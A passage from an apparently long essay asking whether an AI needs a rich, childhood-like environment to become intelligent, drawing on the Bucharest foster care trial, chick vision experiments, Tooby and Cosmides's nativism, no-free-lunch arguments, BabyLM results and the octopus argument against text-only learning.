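The Bucharest Early Intervention Project removed this problem by assigning children at random. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson et al., 2007) describes the trial. Romania kept many abandoned children in institutions with few staff, where they ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed timetable. The researchers started with 187 children under 31 months old and excluded 51 for medical reasons. They drew numbered slips of paper from a hat to assign half of the other 136 to foster care and half to stay where they were. Bucharest had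 almost no foster care at the time, so the researchers recruited and paid 56 foster families. They also followed 72 local children who had always lived with their parents.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports how the participants scored when tested again at 18. The table gives the average scores. The tests differed by age, so comparing the groups at one age is safer than following a group over time.

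| Group | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

Foster care clearly helped, and the benefit of about nine points at 18 is large for a programme that had ended nearly 14 years earlier. Jenna Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, reports that an analysis of nearly two decades of the project's data also found stable benefits, with IQ among the outcomes that improved most. If anything, the comparison understates the effect, because it kept all 68 children assigned to stay in institutions in their original group, though only 20 were still there by 54 months. The researchers had let children leave whenever the authorities found them a family.

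The effect of age at placement is less clear. At 42 months, children who had joined a foster family before they were 18 months old scored 94.4 on average. Those placed at 18 to 24 months scored 89.0, those placed at 24 to 30 months 80.1, and those placed later 79.7. A year later, the averages in the same order were 84.8, 86.7, 78.1 and 71.5, and the differences were no longer statistically clear. Some groups were very small, with only eight or nine children in the one placed latest. Nelson's team thought the results were compatible with a sensitive period in the first two years, but preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier placement is better. By 18, age at placement accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ among the foster children.

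The gap of roughly 21 points between the foster children and those who had always lived at home is harder to interpret, because chance did not decide which children grew up at home. The institutionalised children had weighed about 570 grams less at birth, so some of the gap may have begun in the womb.

Nelson's team starts from the idea that a young brain needs an "expectable" environment, which includes patterned light, ordinary language and responsive carers. On that view, the children's need seems experience-expectant. But a foster family changes nearly everything at once. The child hears more language and gets more attention, and may also eat better and go to a better school. Any of these could have raised IQ, and some supply information that any learner would need.

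Humphreys and colleagues examined what might explain the effect of foster care on IQ at 18. The quality of early care statistically accounted for 49 per cent of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment to the carer for 71 per cent. These percentages can't be added together because the two factors overlap. Height, weight and the other physical measures they tested did not account for the effect. This suggests that feeling safe with an adult matters for a child's intelligence, though the researchers could not assign secure attachments at random, and a more able child might find it easier to form one.

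If attachment is the main reason, we can learn little about AI from the trial, since a system with no need to feel safe can't suffer from feeling unsafe. We can learn more if the main reason is conversation. Foster care produced its clearest gain in verbal comprehension, about 11 points, while the gain of about 6 points in reasoning about pictures and patterns could have been chance. These results fit the conversation explanation a little better, but the trial wasn't designed to separate the two.

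### Animals that start out able

Kittens, rats and children are helpless at birth, but a newly hatched chick pecks for food, and a newborn deer can find its mother's nipple and run with the herd within hours. Biologists call species with helpless young altricial, and species like chickens and deer precocial. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots* (2005), Sloman and Chappell argued that the terms apply better to skills than to whole species, since most animals have some skills of each kind. Designers could then decide, for each of a robot's skills, whether to build it in or let the robot learn it.

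Sloman and the biologist Chappell list conditions that lead evolution to favour inborn skills or learned ones. A skill tends to be inborn if the animal has no opportunity to learn it, no time, or no chance of surviving its mistakes. Young blackcaps make their first migration on their own, wildebeest calves must keep up with the herd soon after birth, and a bird that nests on a cliff may die if it flies badly the first time. Learning is more useful in a world that changes. Fleeing prey is less predictable than grass, which may be why hunters tend to have helpless young while many grazers can run almost at once. Learning also takes a lot of effort and energy, because parents have to feed and guard the young, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

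By the same reasoning, a flight control system should have most of its skills from the start, because mistakes would be disastrous. A robot that looks after elderly people would face so many different homes and habits that it would have to learn.

Sloman and Chappell think that even animals born helpless start with more than a general ability to learn from rewards. Rats easily learn to connect a taste with sickness, or a bell with an electric shock, but fail to connect a noise with sickness or a taste with a shock, so even their learning comes with expectations about what causes what. Sloman and Chappell conjecture that humans and some other animals inherit something more abstract, a set of methods for trying things out, storing useful pieces of knowledge and combining them. Their only demonstration is a small program that builds long actions out of shorter ones it has already learned. With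 the right practice problems, it can suddenly solve counting tasks that it would otherwise fail to solve.

Precocial animals show that an individual can be very capable without a rich childhood, but selection had been shaping that capability for millions of years. A fall from a cliff kills a fledgling, whereas a robot can fall thousands of times in a simulation, and its makers can then copy the skill it learns into every other robot. Each copy is capable from the start, like the deer, so a rich environment might be necessary only for the first machine of a kind.

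### Chicks and neural networks in the same box

Chicks are also useful because they can live alone from the day they hatch, so an experimenter can control every object they see. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, which is itself something to look at and learn from.

Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each of them alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a shape on one of the screens, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to an object they see early in life and like to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed this shape on one wall, from the familiar range of angles and eleven new ones, and an unfamiliar shape on the other. The chicks recognised their own shape from the new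 angles too, even when its image differed more from what they had seen before than the image of the unfamiliar shape did.

Recognising an object from a new angle is hard, but these chicks could do it after a week with very little to see. Many psychologists would conclude that chicks hatch knowing a good deal about objects. To test whether they need that knowledge, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what an animal moving around in it would see. They trained neural networks from scratch on 10,000 of these pictures, unlabelled. Then they stopped the training and tested whether a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned to tell the two shapes apart from new angles. Networks trained in five different ways scored between 68.5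 and 82.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

The design of these networks helped them somewhat, because it builds in the assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together. Even without training, they scored between 60 and 76 per cent, depending on their size. But vision transformers, which lack that assumption and resemble the networks used in language models, also learned the task, though not quite as well. Unlike the chicks, the classifier had labelled examples to learn from, but most of the networks that learned from the order of the pictures also passed a version of the test without labels.

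Although the chamber was bare, a chick inside it saw a great many views. The team roughly estimates that the 80,000 pictures in its largest training sets correspond to only about four hours of a chick's life. Seeing a single object from very many positions provides a lot of information about how an object's appearance changes as the viewer moves.

In the experiment most relevant to Corwin's question, Pandey and colleagues replaced the chamber with the real world by training the same kinds of networks on video from cameras that adults had worn during their everyday activities. Some networks did better with the everyday video, some with the chamber, and others about equally well with both. A rich environment was therefore no great advantage for this task. However, the networks trained in the chamber had already seen one of the two test shapes, and the others had not. Telling two shapes apart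 is also a very small part of seeing, and a network raised in the chamber would presumably be unable to make sense of a scene as varied as a kitchen.

Learning to see is also easier than learning to see and act together. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison, in which artificial agents moved about in virtual chambers. They learned by reinforcement, driven by a built-in form of curiosity. Like chicks, the agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, whereas almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The same surroundings had produced different abilities in different learners, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect.

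Chicks also need the right kind of input. In the three experiments of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. They also need to see objects move slowly and smoothly. Meeting these needs makes a chick's world more like the one in which chickens evolved, but not richer in the ordinary sense.

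### What carries over to a learner that did not evolve

The same laboratory's latest work concerns development before birth. While an animal is still in the womb or the egg, waves of activity sweep across its retina, although there is nothing to see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained vision transformers on up to 160,000 frames. The early layers became sensitive to edges, while the later layers became sensitive to shapes and came to respond to larger areas of the picture. Newborn visual systems have all three features. When the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, the networks developed none of these features.

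They conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. This goes too far, because genes help to build the retina that makes the waves. The experiment shows that a general learner could get this structure from the waves, but not that chicks do. Still, the networks needed strikingly little, since the waves contain no objects, no company and nothing to act on.

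Chicks and transformers both need smooth motion because they share a way of learning that depends on it, not because all learning does. These transformers learn by treating frames less than a third of a second apart as views of the same thing, so scrambling the frames removes their only clue. Most of the networks in the 2024 study learned from separate still pictures and could recognise the shapes anyway, so the task itself doesn't require smooth motion.

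Studies of animals and children can't by themselves settle whether a machine would need a rich environment to become intelligent. The chick experiments control the environment almost perfectly but test one visual skill. The Bucharest trial measures something much closer to general intelligence, but it changed so much in the children's lives that nobody can say which part was essential. The evidence best supports the view that a learner must get information it doesn't already have, and that a learner that has to act also needs information about the effects of its actions. Deadlines for learning, attachment to a carer and rivalry between two eyes look like features of particular animals.

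Features of animals can still be worth copying. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) borrows from the way babies' spontaneous movements change during early infancy. Artificial agents often explore by adding random variation to their actions, and the researchers changed the pattern of that variation during training to match the changes in babies' movements. In the simulations tried so far, the agents learned better overall than with the usual kinds of random variation. Agents with the usual kinds also learned, so the babies' pattern was helpful but not necessary.

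## How much a learner must have built in

The examples of the alligator eggs and the pool table are compatible with a mind of very simple design, provided it can respond in some way to its surroundings. But in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides also make a much stronger claim. They argue that a mind, evolved or artificial, can't learn anything complicated if it has only content-independent mechanisms, and so no built-in content, however rich its environment. If they are right, neither Corwin's virtual world nor the real world could have made a blank AI intelligent.

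### Too many possibilities

Suppose a person can do only one of 100 things each minute, such as raise an arm or toss a book. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a million after three, a trillion after six, and 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, after an hour. A computer checking a trillion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

The number of possible sequences of actions grows explosively as the sequences get longer, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Most of the sequences achieve nothing and many are fatal, so a creature that chose at random would soon die, and one that tried to compare them all would never act. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that flexibility is useless by itself. An animal also needs a goal and some way of working out which actions will probably reach it.

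Any set of observations a learner sees fits infinitely many explanations. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives the example of guessing the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. But the rule 2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of n, and then 42. Nothing in the four numbers favours 10, but people choose it because they prefer simple rules. A preference of this kind, which a learner has before it sees the data, is called an inductive bias.

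Tooby and Cosmides connect this with the frame problem. They use the term for the general failure of systems without enough built-in structure to solve real problems, though in AI it first referred to the narrower puzzle of how a program can keep track of everything an action leaves unchanged. A frame specifies what kinds of things there are, what one might do with them and what counts as success. In a frame for objects, a person is a solid body that can't pass through a wall. In a frame for a football match, the same person belongs to one of two sides with incompatible goals. AI researchers at the time had to build in a lot of knowledge just to get a program to move a few blocks. A learner can't learn from the world the frames it needs to start learning, so Tooby and Cosmides think a programmer must supply an AI's first frames, as natural selection supplied ours.

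They also argue that general methods are bound to be weak. A frog can have a simple insect detector because insects share features that most other objects lack. No equally simple detector would find every kind of object. Any method that works on every problem in a class also works on every problem in a narrower class within it, so widening the class never adds a method and usually removes some. A system meant for every conceivable universe could rely only on the very few things that are true in all of them.

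The logic is sound for methods that stay the same, but a learner changes. The rule "adjust whatever contributed to the mistake" works on a very wide class of problems, and after enough mistakes about insects it may have produced an insect detector. Tooby and Cosmides list adjustment to the consequences of one's actions among the useful general techniques, but they think it isn't enough alone. Their argument is also conditional, because they claim that a mind must get content from elsewhere "when the information available from the world is not sufficient" for learning. Whether it is sufficient depends on how much data the learner gets and how well it uses them, so logic alone can't settle the question.

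### The Iron Law of Intelligence

Tooby (2015) made the boldest version of the claim in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, arguing that any program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding more transistors won't by itself produce intelligence. Evolution instead bundled together many narrow programs, which he calls idiot savants, for things like spatial relations and emotional expressions. Getting these programs to cooperate is hard. For example, when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, his terror of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

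Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, had earlier distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which copes with new ones. A rice cooker has a little dedicated intelligence. They accepted that people have improvisational intelligence but found it deeply puzzling. They tentatively explained it as a large bundle of specialised programs, together with machinery that tracks where each piece of information applies.

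Another point in Tooby's essay supports the evolutionary answer. He says that evolution has tried only a tiny and special subset of the possible programs, and that there is no limit to how strange the thinking of new ones could become. This suggests that human needs belong to one kind of mind, whereas the Iron Law is about all minds.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. An AI might need a great deal of built-in content that is nothing like a child's. Or children's needs might be quirks of their ancestry, while a single general learner with enough data could manage with hardly any built-in content. Yudkowsky's argument from human design requires only that human needs be specific to humans. His argument still holds if the Iron Law is false, but the environment then matters more, because a learner must get from it whatever its makers don't build in.

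### What no free lunch proves

A set of mathematical results from the 1990s, known as the "no free lunch" theorems, seems to support the Iron Law. The best known, by David Wolpert, concerns a learner that sees some items labelled 0 or 1 and has to guess the label of a new one. For every possible labelling of all the items that gives the new item a 0, there is another that differs only in giving it a 1. The learner sees the same data in both cases and makes the same guess, so it is right in exactly one of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner is therefore right half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

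So a learner needs some inductive bias. The theorem does not show that the bias has to be about faces, snakes or grammar. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain, its average counts all labellings equally, and nearly all of them are random noise that nobody could learn. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of digits x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a random string of n bits,

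P( K(x) ≤ n − k ) ≤ 2¹⁻ᵏ

With k = 21, fewer than one string in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than itself.

Real data are very different, as Goldblum and colleagues show by using trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets. In a hypothetical example, a million yes-or-no labels would normally take a million bits to store. If a network's predictions reduced that to 500,000 bits, and the compressed network took up another 200,000, then 700,000 bits would be enough to recover every label from the items. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much.

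Researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks made useful predictions, although the pictures looked nothing like natural images. Language models assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences of numbers even before training, when their weights were random.

A preference for simplicity is built in, but it isn't content in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, because it applies equally to every subject. It works across subjects because so much of this world has simple patterns. The Iron Law is true across all conceivable problems, but an AI only has to handle the ones it will meet. Tooby likewise remarks that animals never had to solve every hypothetically possible problem.

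### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Rich Sutton drew what he called a bitter lesson from the history of his field. As computers got faster, programs that relied on search and learning kept overtaking programs that had researchers' own knowledge built in. Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay quote Sutton's conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

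Tooby and Cosmides reported almost the opposite in 1992, when general-purpose systems were failing at nearly every complicated real task. They were right about the programs of the time. But they also listed neural networks among the technologies that had raised false hopes of a general learner, and they expected every new technology to need specialised content because that need was "a logical inevitability".

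Goldblum and colleagues describe how general neural networks replaced methods that people had designed for single tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. Transformers, the networks behind language models, now handle text, images and tables with much the same design. Language models have learned grammar, translation and programming although nobody wrote the rules of any language into them.

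Combinatorial explosion doesn't stop these networks because training doesn't try the possibilities one by one. After a mistake, the training program calculates, for all the weights at once, which small changes would reduce the error, and makes them. This procedure, gradient descent, provides the guidance that Tooby and Cosmides say any flexible mind must have, but the same procedure is used to learn subjects as different as chess and Chinese.

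Learning with little built in can still fail when the learner has to act. Karpathy described one such failure in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Years earlier, at OpenAI, he had worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they begin with a language model. As Tooby and Cosmides would have predicted, something had to narrow the choices before trial and error could work, but pretraining did this rather than a programmer.

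The bitter lesson summarizes what worked for people who could count on faster computers and more data every year. It doesn't show that built-in content is useless to a learner that can't count on either, such as a child.

### What a genome can hold

George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company comma, once used human DNA to decide what engineers may build into a program. In *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024), he recalls reasoning that a driving program shouldn't contain anything about traffic cones because DNA doesn't. He then asks why programmers should be allowed to write in what DNA does contain, since evolution found that by search too.

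Zador estimates how much of the brain's wiring the genome could specify. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or three quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, so at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the cell at the other end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds to six orders of magnitude. The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, so its list would need only about 60,000 bits, and its wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

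Human genes must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. For example, the rule that every cell connects to its four nearest neighbours would wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit on what genes can pass from one generation to the next the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it favours rules that are general enough to reuse, which may explain why the parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound have similar wiring. Some lungfish have a genome 40 times larger than ours, so larger genomes are possible and the small size of ours may be an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* supports this idea with simulations, which suggest that squeezing a network through a much smaller "genome" leads to simple circuits that can adapt to change.

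Zador believes that most animal behaviour is inborn. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the burrow of its own. Natural selection favours learning over inborn behaviour only when learning leads to a better adult, because young animals are more likely to die while they are still learning. If one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, and a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, more of the rival's young will die in that month.

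The size of the genome is compatible with both Zador's reusable rules and Tooby and Cosmides's hundreds of specialised programs. Six billion bits is far less than a list of the brain's wiring would need, but it is ample for a set of instructions, since it would hold more than 100 million words of plain English. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a small part of it could describe many special preferences.

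Zador also thought that only a machine built like a brain could match human abilities. He wrote that the networks of 2019 could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in language and most kinds of reasoning, though their design is not much like a brain's. His doubts about building nests and loading dishwashers concerned physical skill, where progress has been slower.

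### The newborn zebra

Patel asked Karpathy why an AI shouldn't learn about the world from scratch, as an animal does. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, and running is far too complicated to learn by trial and error in that time. Engineers can't rerun the evolution that prepared the zebra, so they train a network to imitate internet documents. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution". Like evolution, it produces something with a lot of knowledge and ability before trial and error begins.

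Patel objected that evolution can't have given us much knowledge, because the genome is too small to hold it. He said evolution gave us an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy agreed that the difference matters, but said that pretraining gives a model both facts and circuits for solving problems and for learning from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. He suspects that the facts hinder the model, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

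A simulation illustrates how a network could inherit a talent for learning without any knowledge. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, bred networks to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Each generation trained for a while, and the networks that then did best had offspring, which inherited their parents' weights from *before* the training, with small random changes. After 4,000 generations, the newborn networks were no better at the task than the first generation, but they mastered it in 148 rounds of training, while a network without such ancestors needed 1,597. The editors of the journal, *eLife*, call the evidence incomplete. The networks also inherited all their weights, with no bottleneck, and their ancestors had practised the same task, so the result is only weak evidence about general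 ability.

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, though his argument is about whether AI will improve suddenly. He points out that when a generation of animals dies, what its members learned during their lives is lost. Pretraining differs in this respect because it draws on what millions of people learned and wrote down.

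Pretraining either removes the need for built-in content or supplies it, depending on whether one compares a newborn to the model before or after pretraining. An untrained transformer has almost no content but becomes a capable model if it gets enough data, which refutes the claim that a blank learner will fail in any environment. The pretrained model is more like the zebra, and Karpathy's web agent shows how much it matters to start from one. So Tooby and Cosmides seem to be right that acting well in a complicated world takes a lot of prior content, but wrong about where that content must come from.

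They could still reply that natural selection supplied the model's frames indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. This is a fair point about language models, but it doesn't apply to AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned from the rules alone to play Go better than any human. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and no one has yet trained a system with broad, human-like competence without human data.

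### A child's ration of words

Children learn a language from far fewer words than language models are usually trained on. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need more than a million years to hear that much.

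Noam Chomsky long argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Researchers have tested this since 2023 with the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. At the rates above, a child takes about one and a half to five years to hear 10 million words.

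The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on this test. On a set of language understanding tests, the models still fell short of both Llama and people.

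The fourth challenge, BabyLM (2026), is part of a conference and keeps the same limits. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that ranked eighth of 127 on BLiMP in the 10-million-word division. It scored 72.3 per cent, against 65.2 for the organisers' basic model. On EWoK, which tests simple knowledge of the world and where guessing again gives 50 per cent, it scored only 52.9 but still came sixth. In the larger division, the best EWoK score when the paper appeared was 59.5. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears thus learn a fair amount of grammar but little about the world.

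Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, are more sceptical. They find that models trained on child-like data generally do worse than people on tests of grammar. The models also have an advantage over children because they typically go through the data several times, and recent rules allow ten passes. The organisers of the earlier challenges defended repetition by arguing that people can relearn from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for that assumption.

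The data aren't always very child-like either. Only about 10 per cent of the words used to train the winner of the second challenge came from speech to children, and the winner in the smaller division of the third used none. This makes the models harder to use as explanations of children, but it bears on whether rich environments matter. If childhood experience were especially good for learning, imitating it should help, and so far it has not helped much. Bazin and colleagues report that child-like data have mixed effects. Putting the easy material first, as Smith and Gasser's account of babies would suggest, doesn't consistently improve results. Orders that depend on the model's own progress help more. In 2025 the challenge let models interact with a larger teacher model, and Charpentier and colleagues found this less effective than ordinary pretraining on text.

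Language models seem to need much more data than any child gets to learn some abilities. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test their models by putting examples in a prompt, but the models had not learned to use them. Earlier work found that the circuits behind this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need at least 250 years to hear that much, yet a two-year-old can already learn a new name from one example. The models also differ from children in how they learn. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), neither the new models nor the basic ones did well on tests of human-likeness. The organisers' basic model in the larger division tended, if anything, to learn words in the opposite order to children.

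So children have an advantage that today's general learners lack, but the competition doesn't show what it is. They might be born with knowledge of grammar, as Chomsky thinks, or have a better general method of learning. They also see and touch what people are talking about, while the models get only words.

### A year and a half through one child's eyes

Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. One network processed pictures from the video and another processed transcripts of what adults said to him. Training made the two networks' outputs similar when a picture and a phrase occurred together, and different when they did not. The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four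 pictures, and it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

This model learned to connect many words to the right objects by tracking which words tended to appear with which objects. It lacked the built-in assumption, which Tooby and Cosmides attribute to children, that a new word refers to a whole object. It learned from a small fraction of what the child saw and heard.

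The test was easy, though. It covered nouns for visible things, and choosing among four pictures is much easier than talking. The child and the adults around him had also helped select the data. He turned his head towards things that interested him, and they talked about what he was looking at. A camera fixed in one place would have recorded much less useful data.

Researchers are now turning this approach into a competition like BabyLM. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a challenge for models that learn from both images and words. The challenge aims to close the gap between how much data such models need and how much infants need.

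### Specialised but not inborn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a different reason to doubt that specialised abilities must be built in. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she starts from reading. Skilled readers recognise words quickly and automatically, using a particular patch of the cortex. Writing is too recent for reading to be an evolved adaptation, so children must build this specialised equipment by learning from others. A scientist who knew nothing of history might still take reading for an adaptation because it has these features.

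Heyes thinks the same is true of several abilities that evolutionary psychologists regard as inborn, including imitation, understanding other people's thoughts and even language. In her view, genes supply a modest starter kit that makes human babies unusually sociable, draws their attention to faces and voices, and gives them more powerful general learning and memory than other apes. Culture then supplies the specialised mechanisms, and a group that develops better ones passes them on.

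If she is right, Tooby and Cosmides could be correct that an adult mind is full of specialised machinery but wrong that natural selection put it there. Trained neural networks give her some indirect support, because they also develop specialised parts under a general learning rule. Other people also play a larger role in childhood in her theory than in theirs, because children get some of the machinery from them as well as the information it works on.

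Language is the hardest case for the developmental view, because children everywhere learn to talk without lessons, which isn't true of reading. The BabyLM results support the view a little, since models with no built-in grammar learn a good deal of it from roughly the number of words that a child hears. But even after reading those words up to ten times, the models still make mistakes that people don't.

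## Whether intelligence needs senses and a body

Language models are the largest test so far of whether a system can become intelligent without a childhood spent seeing and touching things. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on text alone. It could explain how to mend a cup's broken handle without ever having seen or held a cup. In 2004, Goertzel had doubted that a program could get common sense from ordinary text, because it would already need common sense to understand the text.

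Yudkowsky had been even more doubtful in 2002. He gave "we tried it and it didn't work" as one reason to think that intelligence without senses was a bad approach. He admitted that this argument was far too general, since attempts to build an intelligence that couldn't walk on two legs had failed too. His better reason was that evolution probably built human reasoning on top of the brain tissue for sight and hearing, which our ancestors had long before they could reason and which used energy even when idle. A designer might replace the senses with something simpler that served the same purpose.

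The programs that had failed included semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled points joined by labelled lines, such as a line marked "is a" from "canary" to "bird". Such a network contains only what somebody has entered. A language model has no senses either, but it is trained on millions of examples of how people use each word. Yudkowsky's summary described the programs of his time fairly but was a poor guide to later ones. His more careful point has held up better, because a language model may have a substitute for whatever senses contribute.

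### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against learning from text alone in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020). According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at a leading conference on language technology.

Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation

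M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey. M contains every pair (e, i) in which e can convey i. Most intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. A learner that sees only form gets expressions without any intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which intents each expression can convey.

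They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and chat through a cable on the seabed. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, which works well for small talk. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions and asks how B's turned out. The octopus can send congratulations, but it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can't build the catapult or improve it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

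Part of this argument is a prediction about behaviour, and it has failed. Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a well-known model of the time, and its replies were useless, but current models offer sensible suggestions. They have a great advantage over the octopus, which heard only two people, because they were trained on text by millions of authors, including many who wrote about bears, ropes and levers. The adviser also doesn't need to handle a stick, because A knows which things on the beach are sticks and so connects the words to the world.

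The other part concerns grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without grounding to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who would go endlessly from one unknown symbol to another. On this view, a model's word "bear" might not refer to bears even if all its advice about them was excellent. Philosophers still dispute this, but engineers can measure the quality of the advice without settling the dispute, and most of the argument about rich environments is about abilities that can be measured.

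Bender and Koller limited their claim to learners that learn only from linguistic form. It doesn't cover models that also learn from pictures or from the results of their own actions, as most leading models now do.

### How prediction forces a model to learn about the world

Training penalises a language model by −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a story reads: "Anna put the key in the tin and went out. Tom moved it to his coat. When Anna came back, she looked for the key in the". A model that uses only the fact that both places were mentioned might give "tin" and "coat" a probability of one half each, so its penalty is 1 bit when the next word is "tin". A model that tracks what Anna saw might give "tin" a probability of 0.95, which reduces the penalty to 0.07 bits.

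Training on a single story hardly changes a model's weights. But across millions of stories, a model predicts better if it distinguishes where a thing is from where somebody thinks it is, and training adjusts the weights only to reduce prediction error. A model could also memorise the stories, but that wouldn't help it with new ones.

This is how language models escape Goertzel's circle. A model can lower its penalty a little by learning which words are common, then more by learning which words go together, and each improvement makes further patterns easier to find. At no stage must it understand a whole text before it can learn from it. (It does take a great deal of text, since the models with a child's ration of words learned little about the world.)

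An experiment with a board game shows that the process can produce an internal picture of something the model has never seen. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. A program had generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. The transformer received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent.

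The researchers then trained a second, small network to read the contents of every square from the activity inside the transformer. This network was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when it read an untrained transformer. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different disc on a square, the transformer mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal board to choose moves.

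Othello has a small board and exact rules, and a game's list of moves completely determines the position, but ordinary writing leaves out most of what happens. People seldom describe, for example, how far to bend each finger when picking up a sleeping cat. A model can lower its penalty only by learning things that affect what people write, so it probably learns least about what they rarely put into words.

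### What text carries and what it leaves out

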